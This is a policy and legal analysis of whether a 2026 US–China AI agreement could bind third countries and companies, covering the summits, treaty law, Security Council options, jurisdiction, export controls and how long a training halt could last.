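# Whether a US–China AI agreement can bind countries and companies outside it

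## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and who is outside it

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. The two governments compete over the technology, but they have also talked about its dangers on and off since 2024. The talks picked up in 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November, and AI came up each time. They expect to meet again in mid-December.

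Only the United States and China would be parties to an agreement between them. Every other country would be a third state, meaning one that has not joined the agreement. Companies, research groups, individuals and criminal groups, together called "private actors", would not be parties either, wherever they are. The agreement might restrain these outsiders in law or in practice. It is binding in law on an outsider if it creates a legal duty for that outsider, and effective in practice if it changes what the outsider does or can do, with or without a duty. For example, a laboratory that cannot buy the computers it needs is restrained even if no law forbids its work.

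### The meetings of 2026

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in May 2024. It produced no joint statement or project, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's administration then showed little interest in reviving the dialogue until spring 2026.

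Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". On the flight home, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", but named none. The summit ended without a signed text on AI, a working group or a schedule, The Next Web reported in *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Some websites have since wrongly described the result as a signed AI pact. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments, but Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not yet formally announced it. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to propose while the two countries were competing.

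The September meeting, in Washington, produced more. A few days earlier, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out export controls, the laws that require a government licence to send goods such as advanced chips abroad. China's commerce ministry later counted an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the first AI dialogue, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). After the summit, both governments published nearly the same two sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They said they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text has "Super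 Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not limit the talks to machines that surpass people.

The incident channel is still mostly an intention. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents it was for. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The Chinese side appears to see the same gaps. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account with ties to Chinese state television, listed issues for the next round: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens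 if one side fails to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They met for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and Trump was also thinking about trade and Iran. Two claims about AI came out of the meeting, and neither is firm.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Nobody has published what those guardrails are. On the same day, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

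Back in the United States, Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his wording shifted between "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A rule for every decision would cover an air-defence gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, while a rule for major operations probably would not. Xiong (2026) reproduced the official Chinese account of the meeting in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In that account, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of guardrails or a military pledge. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep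 humans in charge of military AI*.

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published five days after the Shenzhen summit, still described it as scheduled for that month, and no readout of a session has surfaced. Officials may regard the summit itself as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but the official Chinese account does not describe it as a session of the dialogue.

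Export controls have moved faster. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. On 24 November, according to a Caixin headline, the United States added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese firm Alibaba, to its export-control blacklist.

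Neither government has so far published anything that limits the development of AI. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue covered exchanges on how to test models before release and warnings about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that his description included no commitment to slow down. The US and China have made only political commitments, which are promises not meant to create legal duties, and most of these require little even of the two countries themselves.

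The question about outsiders therefore concerns a stronger agreement that the two governments might reach later. Abiri suggests in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A more ambitious agreement could ban the largest training runs or the publication of the most capable models. Each of these rules would lose some or all of its value if a developer in a third country could ignore it. Bessent's stated aim in May, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, directly concerns outsiders.

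### Why training takes thousands of chips

Much of the debate centers on AI chips, processors built to carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training a model means showing it text or other data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of one. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would then need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or FLOP. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is the usual yardstick for computing power and manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. One H100 would need about 9,500 years to train this model, and 35,000 of them, in constant communication with one another, would need about 100 days.

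That arithmetic is why proposals for an agreement often contain a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which the parties would forbid or monitor a training run. Crossing a high threshold in a reasonable time takes tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them, which are hard to acquire without suppliers noticing. In May the US government cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to The Next Web. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so one firm's full allowance could finish the training run described above in under seven weeks.

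Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters fits into the memory of about 25 H100s, which is a few servers. Serving millions of customers takes many more chips, but a single user needs only one copy. A limit on chips therefore restricts training a new frontier model much more than using an existing one.

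### The outsiders

In a May interview transcribed by Geopolitechs, Trump said of the AI race, "Now it is mostly the two of us", but added that other nations were in it too. Those nations differ a good deal in how they could affect an agreement.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have the most leverage because their firms control chokepoints in the making of AI chips. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips. This report calls the four "supplier states", using "state" for Taiwan only for convenience, since its status is disputed.

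Some other countries outside the agreement have their own AI developers or large data centres. France has Mistral, which trains large models, and the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia host a lot of computing power. Many more countries have neither, and mainly have to choose whose technology to use. In July, 28 countries, most of them in the developing world, entered AI partnerships with China at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

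Companies outside the two countries can matter even when their home states do not. The US government has blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian firms, which shows that it already treats some of these companies as a gap in its controls.

Users of open-weight models are harder to locate. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, which anyone can download and run. Once copies are on private machines, the developer cannot recall them, and neither government has an obvious way to do so.

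Of those outside the agreement, criminal groups have the least interest in obeying anyone. Bessent said in November, in the interview carried by AsiaOne, that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but he did not say who the attackers were. He concluded that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which requires no agreement with China.

The two governments disagree about how much say third states should have. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). 玉渊谭天 also wanted more countries to have a voice. In Shenzhen, by contrast, Trump opposed global rules. China gives up little by taking its position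 while no strong agreement is under discussion, and it may partly want support from the countries that have joined its partnerships.

### Three ways of restraining an outsider

One way to bind an outsider is to give it a legal duty. A state ordinarily has to consent to such a duty, because treaty law does not let two countries legislate for a third. For a company, a government with authority over it has to turn the agreement into domestic law. The United States and China could do this fairly directly for developers on their own territory. A legal duty lets others point to a breach and demand a remedy, but it restrains little if nobody enforces it.

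A second way is to give the outsider a reason to comply. The two governments could offer chips, access to their best models or a share in the benefits of AI to those who follow the rules, and threaten sanctions against those who don't. The American licences for the H200 already work partly like this. Chinese buyers who want the chips must certify that they will not put them to military use, and an American laboratory must verify each shipment, according to The Next Web. The two governments could similarly supply a third state only if it promises to respect a training threshold.

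Any such offer becomes less attractive as buyers' alternatives improve. Bessent said in the AsiaOne interview that by November Chinese firms were placing few orders for the H200 while China tried to build up its own chip industry, which he judged to be many years behind. A buyer with even a distant prospect of self-sufficiency may prefer an inferior chip without conditions.

The third way is to deny the outsider the means to act against the agreement. A developer that cannot get enough AI chips cannot carry out a very large training run, regardless of what its government has signed or what it thinks of the rules. This does not need the outsider's consent, but it needs the cooperation of everyone who could supply whatever is being withheld, and several of those suppliers are in third states. It also has to happen early, because stopping a company from buying 35,000 chips is a different problem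 from taking back chips it already has.

In practice these methods overlap, since the threat of losing supplies is itself a reason to comply. How well they work depends on the outsider. The French government can take on a legal duty, weigh an offer and be hurt by losing access to chips. A criminal group will ignore a legal duty and has little reason to accept an offer, so the remaining option is to deny it supplies. It is too late for that if the group wants an open-weight model that is already online.

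## What treaty law says about states and companies that did not sign

Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, cover how a treaty affects states outside it (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it "without its consent". People who disagree about the value of a US–China deal accept this rule but dispute how much it matters in practice.

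The convention is itself a treaty, and several countries that matter here have not joined it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* shows that China joined in 1997 and that the United States signed in 1970 but never ratified. It does not list France or the United Arab Emirates. This makes little difference, because Article 34 restates an older rule of customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that they are obliged to do it. The US State Department, quoted in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for judges from the American Society of International Law, regards many of the convention's provisions as customary law. France cast the only vote against the convention in 1969, but it objected to a part other than Article 34.

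The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, explained the rule in its 1966 commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*. The commission's members disagreed about whether a treaty can by itself give an outsider rights, but they were in "complete agreement" that the rule has no exceptions for duties.

### What counts as consent

Under Article 35, a treaty creates a duty for a third state only if the parties intended it to and the third state expressly accepts that duty in writing. A minister's speech welcoming a US–China training threshold would therefore not bind the minister's country.

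A dispute between France and Switzerland shows how narrowly courts read consent. France argued that Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles had abolished the old customs-free zones around Geneva. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, but in a note of May 1919 it had accepted the article on certain conditions, including that the zones would survive. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that the article bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it in the note. In the same way, a government could accept a limit on training but refuse to let inspectors into its data centres.

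The International Law Commission described such an acceptance as in effect a second agreement, between the treaty's parties and the third state. Under Article 37, neither side can then change the duty without the other's consent, unless they agreed otherwise.

Consent given under economic pressure can still bind a state. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state agreed to it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Some developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the 1969 conference condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration. On the usual reading, a promise France made in order to keep its access to Nvidia's chips would be valid.

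A treaty can give rights to outside states more easily than it can impose duties on them. Under Article 36, the law presumes that a third state accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise, and a state that uses the right must respect the conditions attached to it. The United States and China could offer every country a right to buy AI chips on condition that it reports large training runs. A country would have to report only if it bought the chips.

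Taiwan is an awkward case because Articles 34 to 38 are about states, and China does not accept that Taiwan is one. China would be unlikely to sign a text that called for the Taiwanese government's formal acceptance, so Taiwan's cooperation would probably have to come through American arrangements or through TSMC.

### Rules that turn into custom

Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from binding, as custom, a state that never accepted it in writing. This happens if states in general come to follow the rule and regard it as law. The Commission gave the example of the Hague Conventions on land warfare, whose rules the Nuremberg tribunal treated as binding on everyone. It added that the duty then comes from the custom, not the treaty, so two governments cannot create it by careful drafting.

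The test for whether a treaty rule has become custom is demanding. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed had become custom and so bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The International Court of Justice disagreed. It accepted that custom can form quickly, but it looked for widespread and almost uniform practice, including by the states most affected, and for evidence that states believed the law required it.

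A limit on AI training would fail that test today. Most countries have never trained a frontier model, but that is because they lack the chips and the money, so their abstention is not evidence of a legal rule. The states most affected would include those with their own developers, such as France. Most international lawyers also accept that a state is not bound by a custom if it objected consistently while the custom was forming.

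A government might instead rely on existing customary law. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If a very large training run endangers everyone, hosting one could arguably breach this duty. The complaining government would have to show that the particular run threatened harm and that the host knew it, but governments disagree about how dangerous such runs are.

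### Treaties said to bind everyone

Some lawyers hold that a few treaties create an "objective regime", a status valid against all states. Anthony Aust, in a textbook chapter, says these treaties concern areas such as the polar regions and international waterways. Such a treaty, though made between a few states, is regarded as being for the benefit of all. The standard example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which twelve states agreed to keep the continent free of military bases and to freeze their disputes over territory. If the doctrine is right, a country that never signed is also barred from building a naval base there.

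The International Law Commission considered an article on treaties that create regimes valid for all states, including those that did not sign, but left it out. Some members wanted the article and cited Antarctica as an example. Others thought that customary law, or the rule on rights for third states, already explained these cases. The Commission doubted that most governments would accept a rule allowing treaties to create such regimes directly.

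Scholars still disagree about objective regimes, which are treaty arrangements said to affect states that did not join them. Martín López, in *Estudio sobre los regímenes objetivos en el derecho de los tratados*, notes that even their existence is in doubt. The book chapter *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* defends the idea that these treaties can affect outside states even where their rules are not customary international law. *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif* offers a more modest version, redefining an objective treaty as one that its parties enforce indirectly, by using lawful means to persuade outsiders not to undermine it.

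None of these versions would help an AI agreement much. The accepted examples concern a particular place, and the states that made the treaty usually had some claim to authority over it. Seven of the twelve Antarctic signatories claimed parts of the continent, and the Ottoman Empire, which signed the 1888 convention on the Suez Canal, was formally sovereign over Egypt. Neither the United States nor China has any such claim to the site of a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The modest version could apply to a US–China agreement, but it only describes persuasion, which the two governments may attempt under any treaty.

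### Orders from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose duties on states that took no part in a negotiation. These duties still rest on consent, because when they joined the UN, states agreed under Article 25 of its Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under other treaties.

The closest model for AI is UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private actors. The Council first declared that the spread of these weapons threatened international peace and security. As a Chatham House briefing paper explained, that finding allowed the Council to make binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution required all states to refrain from supporting private actors who seek such weapons. It also required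 them to pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using the weapons, and to control related materials, including through export controls with penalties. Each state was to send its first report to a Council committee within six months.

These duties fall on governments, so if a country never passes the required law, the country has breached the resolution but a smuggler there has not.

A resolution on AI could similarly oblige every state to forbid training above a threshold and to control chip exports. It could not simply copy the 2004 resolution, which defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A laboratory that trains a model under a government licence arguably falls outside that definition. The 2004 resolution also left states' own weapons programmes mostly to existing treaties, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons,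 which it did not change. No equivalent treaty covers state AI projects.

Winning the votes would be a bigger obstacle. A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Even if the United States and China agreed, France, Russia or the United Kingdom could veto it. France, for example, could block a measure that would stop the French company Mistral from training larger models. If all three abstained, the resolution would still need votes from seven of the ten elected members.

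It is unclear whether the US and China would ask the UN to bind other countries to their agreement. China has called the UN the main channel for governing AI, but in Shenzhen Trump spoke against global rules.

Other countries might also resent the procedure. In 2004, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the permanent members debated an American draft for months before they opened the discussion to the elected members. India and Pakistan questioned whether a council of fifteen members should legislate for all other countries. Dozens of states then missed the deadline for their first report. An AI resolution that two countries settled beforehand would invite the same complaint, and states that resent it could pass weak laws and enforce them slowly.

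### How a treaty reaches a company

Even a treaty that binds France does not normally bind a French company. The company's duties come from the law of a state with jurisdiction over it, meaning the legal authority to make rules for it and enforce them.

Draft AI treaties build on this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which each government promises "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction"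 to exceed the threshold.

Territory and nationality are two of the three grounds on which a state may usually make rules for a company. Territory is the firmest, and it lets the United States regulate anyone who trains a model in a data centre in Texas, whatever their nationality. Nationality lets the United States forbid an American company to train models abroad, but a subsidiary incorporated in France is ordinarily a French company, even if Americans own all of it.

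The most disputed ground for jurisdiction is that conduct abroad has substantial effects at home. American courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on this basis since the 1940s. The European Union's AI Act likewise covers foreign developers who put their models on the European market, although selling there also gives the EU a territorial link. The United States or China could argue that a dangerous model has effects everywhere. That would stretch the doctrine, because a finished training run may harm nobody, and any harm may depend on what someone else later does with the model.

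American export controls still apply to a product after it leaves the United States, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad with American technology. They do not fit neatly under any of these headings, and other countries have at times rejected such claims of jurisdiction. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and the United States lifted the measures within months.

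A state can regulate conduct in many places where it cannot enforce its rules. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An American regulator can fine a French company that has money in New York, but it cannot send inspectors to the company's servers in Abu Dhabi unless the Emirati government lets them in.

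### Why a political promise is weaker still

Everything so far assumes that the two powers sign a treaty. The Vienna Convention's definition, quoted in ASIL's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, covers written agreements between states that are "governed by international law". A political commitment falls outside that definition, so China could break one without acting unlawfully. The United States could protest or retaliate in ways that are already lawful, such as refusing to sell chips, but it could not claim a remedy in an international court.

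Domestic regulators need powers that a legislature has given them, and judges need a law to apply. If Trump and Xi did agree on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, no company can be fined for ignoring them until a government puts them into a law, regulation or licence. Even a binding treaty may not be enough in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

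A government can, however, keep a political promise with powers it already has. The US Commerce Department could write a training threshold into its export licences and punish anyone who violated them. The company's legal obligation would come from the licence, and a later administration could drop the condition without breaking any treaty.

### A French company trains in the Gulf

Suppose the United States and China ratify a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and both pass laws to apply it at home. A company incorporated in Paris then rents 35,000 Nvidia H100s in an Emirati-owned data centre near Abu Dhabi. It trains a model there for about 100 days, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 120 times the limit. The chips left the United States before the treaty took effect, under a licence with no condition on the size of training runs. Neither France nor the United Arab Emirates has accepted the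 treaty.

On these facts, nobody has broken the law. France and the Emirates have no duty under the treaty. The company is neither American nor Chinese, and it trained in neither country. The EU's AI Act does not forbid the training, but it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The company would therefore have to notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks if it planned to offer the model in Europe. The United States could still blacklist the company afterwards, because that would be a policy decision and would not require a violation.

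Small changes to the facts alter the answer.

| Change to the facts | Who has broken which law |
|---|---|
| The export licence forbade training runs above the threshold. | The licence holder has broken US export law. The French company may have too, if it knew of the condition. |
| The treaty bans chip sales to non-parties, and the US government licensed this sale after it took effect. | The United States has breached the treaty. The seller and the French company have broken no law. |
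| An American company runs the data centre, and US law forbids American companies to host such runs anywhere. | The American company has broken US law. |
| France accepted the ban in writing but never passed a law to apply it. | France has breached its agreement with the two powers. The French company has broken no law. |
| The Security Council ordered all states to ban such runs, and France and the Emirates did nothing. | Both states have breached the UN Charter. The French company has broken no law. |

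Licensed sales are the most important case for anyone drafting an agreement. The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The duty falls on the seller's government, which has consented, so France's consent is not needed.

The draft's other main provision, the ban on training by anyone "within its jurisdiction", is less clear in this example. China could argue that American export law still applies to the chips in Abu Dhabi, so Washington should have stopped the training run. Washington could reply that it has authority over the chips but not over the French company using them. Negotiators would do well to settle this in the text.

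The two powers might also want to stop the run themselves. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories to its draft need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The version on the book's website goes further and would let a party, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy AI hardware in a non-party state, on the grounds of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

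That justification is weak under current law. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. An agreement between the United States and China also cannot remove the Emirates' right not to be attacked. If either power bombed the data centre, it would breach the Charter, and the French company would still have broken no law.

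## The case that a two-country deal leaves too much out

The French company in Abu Dhabi broke no law, but that matters only if a company like it could undermine what the United States and China were trying to achieve. The argument that it could rests on four premises: some outsider can build what the two countries have given up, it can do so soon enough to matter, the two countries cannot stop it by any means they are willing to use, and the harm would cross borders. If all four hold, the agreement does not deliver the safety both governments wanted, and each government, expecting this, has a reason to leave.

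People who hold this view disagree about the remedy. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, argue that a halt "must extend to all countries". They want the United States and China to start the halt, then bring in or restrain everyone else. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, warn that if the United States accepts limits, other nations will "catch up or potentially even race ahead". They conclude that the United States should accept no binding limits.

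### Whether an outsider could do it

The best evidence for the first premise comes from South Korea. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked the country third in AI in August 2026. The leading Korean model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the firm's index, which combines the results of many tests, and Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, scored 42. No model from any other country except the United States and China scored higher than these two, though the top American model scored 63.

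Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) reported in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that a company with fewer than 30 employees developed Motif 3 using 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. They put the cost of the computing, including experiments, at about $15 million, which they called "well within budget for every major nation state". A B200 does at least twice as much work per second as an H100. At that rate, 768 B200s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in under three weeks.

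Countries outside the deal also have a motive to build their own AI. In *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, Goldman (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries trying to build alternatives to American and Chinese systems. In June the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew public access to Fable. Kan and colleagues think episodes like this will push more governments to train their own models.

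There are reasons to doubt that any of them can go beyond what the leaders have already done. Motif 3 scored best on the tests in a South Korean government competition, but expert reviewers and users both ranked it last. Its developer may have tuned it to the tests, although Kan and colleagues found the judging opaque and noted that users knew which model they were rating. Europe is further back. The think tank CEPA describes France's Mistral as mid-tier at best, and Brookings says Europe and Japan are at high risk of falling too far behind to catch up.

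Computing power is lopsided too. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. That is plenty for copying last year's best model, but surpassing this year's is harder. South Korea plans to narrow the gap with 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, thousands of times the power that Motif used. Much of that capacity will probably go to American companies.

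### How many months a halt buys

Suppose the two countries stop training new models today and the best outsider is L months behind. If the outsider then advances as fast as the leaders would have done, the halt delays each new capability by about L months. Denying the outsider chips or other inputs adds a further delay, D:

delay bought ≈ L + D

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, they expected the halt to last until the next developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". They based these estimates on country comparisons that Artificial Analysis published in 2025.

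The six-month figure has remained about right. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of July 2026, was about five months behind.

The estimate of a couple of years now looks too long. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) reported that in August, Solar Pro 4 scored one point below MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Upstage's previous model, from April, had scored only 14. The Xiaomi model had tied for first place among open-weight models in late April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Upstage was therefore about four months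 behind the best open-weight models, which were Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months since January. Adding the two lags puts South Korea roughly eight months behind the American leaders. Motif 3 scored higher than Solar Pro 4, so its lag may be a little shorter. Motif 3's developer claims three to five months, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입*.

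Eight months is a rough estimate of the gap last summer, and probably too low. The estimated gap depends heavily on the test used. Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind the United States on the Artificial Analysis index, but about five months behind on Epoch's index, which accounts for how hard each test is. The Korean estimate rests partly on the Artificial Analysis index, which shows the smaller gap. Release dates also hide part of the American lead. Anthropic's employees, for example, had a version of Mythos in February, six weeks before the company announced it.

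Counting backwards can also understate how long a halt could last. A lag of eight months means that the leaders had the outsider's present abilities eight months ago, but the length of a halt depends on how long the outsider will need to reach the leaders' present level. Using trend lines, scaling01 found that Chinese models in July were about six months behind by the backward measure, but would need about 11 months from the April announcement of Mythos to match it. A halt could lengthen the catch-up time further, because weaker developers often learn from the outputs of stronger models and would have no new stronger models to learn from.

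The outsider's speed matters at least as much as its starting point. Suppose the leaders would have needed 24 months to build some dangerous system. An outsider eight months behind and equally fast would build it in month 32, so the halt delays the system by eight months. If the outsider moves at half the leaders' speed after reaching today's frontier, it needs another 48 months and finishes in month 56, a delay of 32 months. The outsiders would probably be slower, at least at first, because they share less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

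Even so, Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because they think nobody knows how to make AI safe once it is much more capable. For a halt that long, it hardly matters whether the Koreans are eight months or two years behind. Nearly all the delay would have to come from D.

### What it would cost to stop them

Scher and colleagues would increase D first with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, then with sanctions and visa bans, and then with unspecified measures to disrupt the project. They expect a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China to bring in almost every other state, or to suppress development in those that refuse.

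Sanctioning a country outside the deal could also hurt the United States. South Korea, for example, is an American ally, and its company SK Hynix is one of Nvidia's most important memory suppliers. Broad sanctions would hurt the American AI industry as well as the Korean one. Withholding Nvidia's chips would be more precise, because South Korea does not yet make competitive AI chips. People who think chip control can make a two-country deal global are relying on that dependence on Nvidia.

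McBride and Thierer doubt that control of this kind can last. They argue that governments could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, very expensive or hard to move. Training a leading AI model is also expensive today, but they expect that to change quickly. Motif built a model for $15 million, which partly supports their view, though the model was well behind the leaders. Better training methods and hidden data centres could weaken control further.

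Only some harms from AI cross borders. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens mostly hurts people at home, but a cyberattack can hit computers in any country. In October, Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected.

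Scher and colleagues go much further. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would threaten everyone wherever it was built. McBride and Thierer do not share that fear. They wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. They worry instead that another country would gain an advantage over the United States.

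### Why a party might leave early

The agreement could fail before any outsider catches up. Suppose both governments expect that in month 20 a third country will pass the level at which they froze AI development. After that, each would be giving up progress for little protection, so each would prefer to restart before then. But if Beijing expects Washington to restart in month 18, it would rather restart in month 17, and Washington can work that out too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so both sides have a motive to leave almost at once, or never to sign.

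The argument is weaker for someone who fears the technology itself. If superintelligence is equally deadly whoever builds it, a party gains nothing by leaving the agreement to build it first, and would do better to try to stop the outsider. Scher and colleagues concede that the choice may not seem so clear to leaders, who might weigh the danger that a secret project succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that mainly fears losing a race has a much stronger reason to leave.

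How quickly the parties could start again also matters. They would still have most of the world's AI chips, and they could follow an outsider's progress through the models it released. A country in that position can safely wait until the outsider is close, provided it trusts the other party to wait too. Most of the pressure to leave early therefore comes from the rivalry between the United States and China. Outsiders add to that pressure by giving both countries a deadline to worry about and a respectable excuse to leave.

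China would have more reason than the United States to worry about AI developers outside the agreement. The main rival that concerns McBride and Thierer is China, which the agreement would cover. The most advanced developers known today outside the two countries are in South Korea, a US ally where American companies rent some of the data centres. If South Korea caught up, Beijing might suspect that the United States had moved its research abroad. Leaving South Korea out could therefore give China a reason not to sign.

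### How many outsiders each kind of deal needs

All of this assumes an agreement that limits what the parties build. Most of the agreements under discussion in 2026 are more modest, and some don't need other countries or companies to take part.

| Agreement | Outsiders who must comply | If one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | None | The two governments get no warnings from that country. |
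| Human control of nuclear weapons | None for the American and Chinese arsenals; seven other nuclear-armed states to cover all of them | The rule still protects against an AI decision in the countries that keep it. |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Every developer that could build one and would release it | Anyone can use the model, or download it if the weights are open. |
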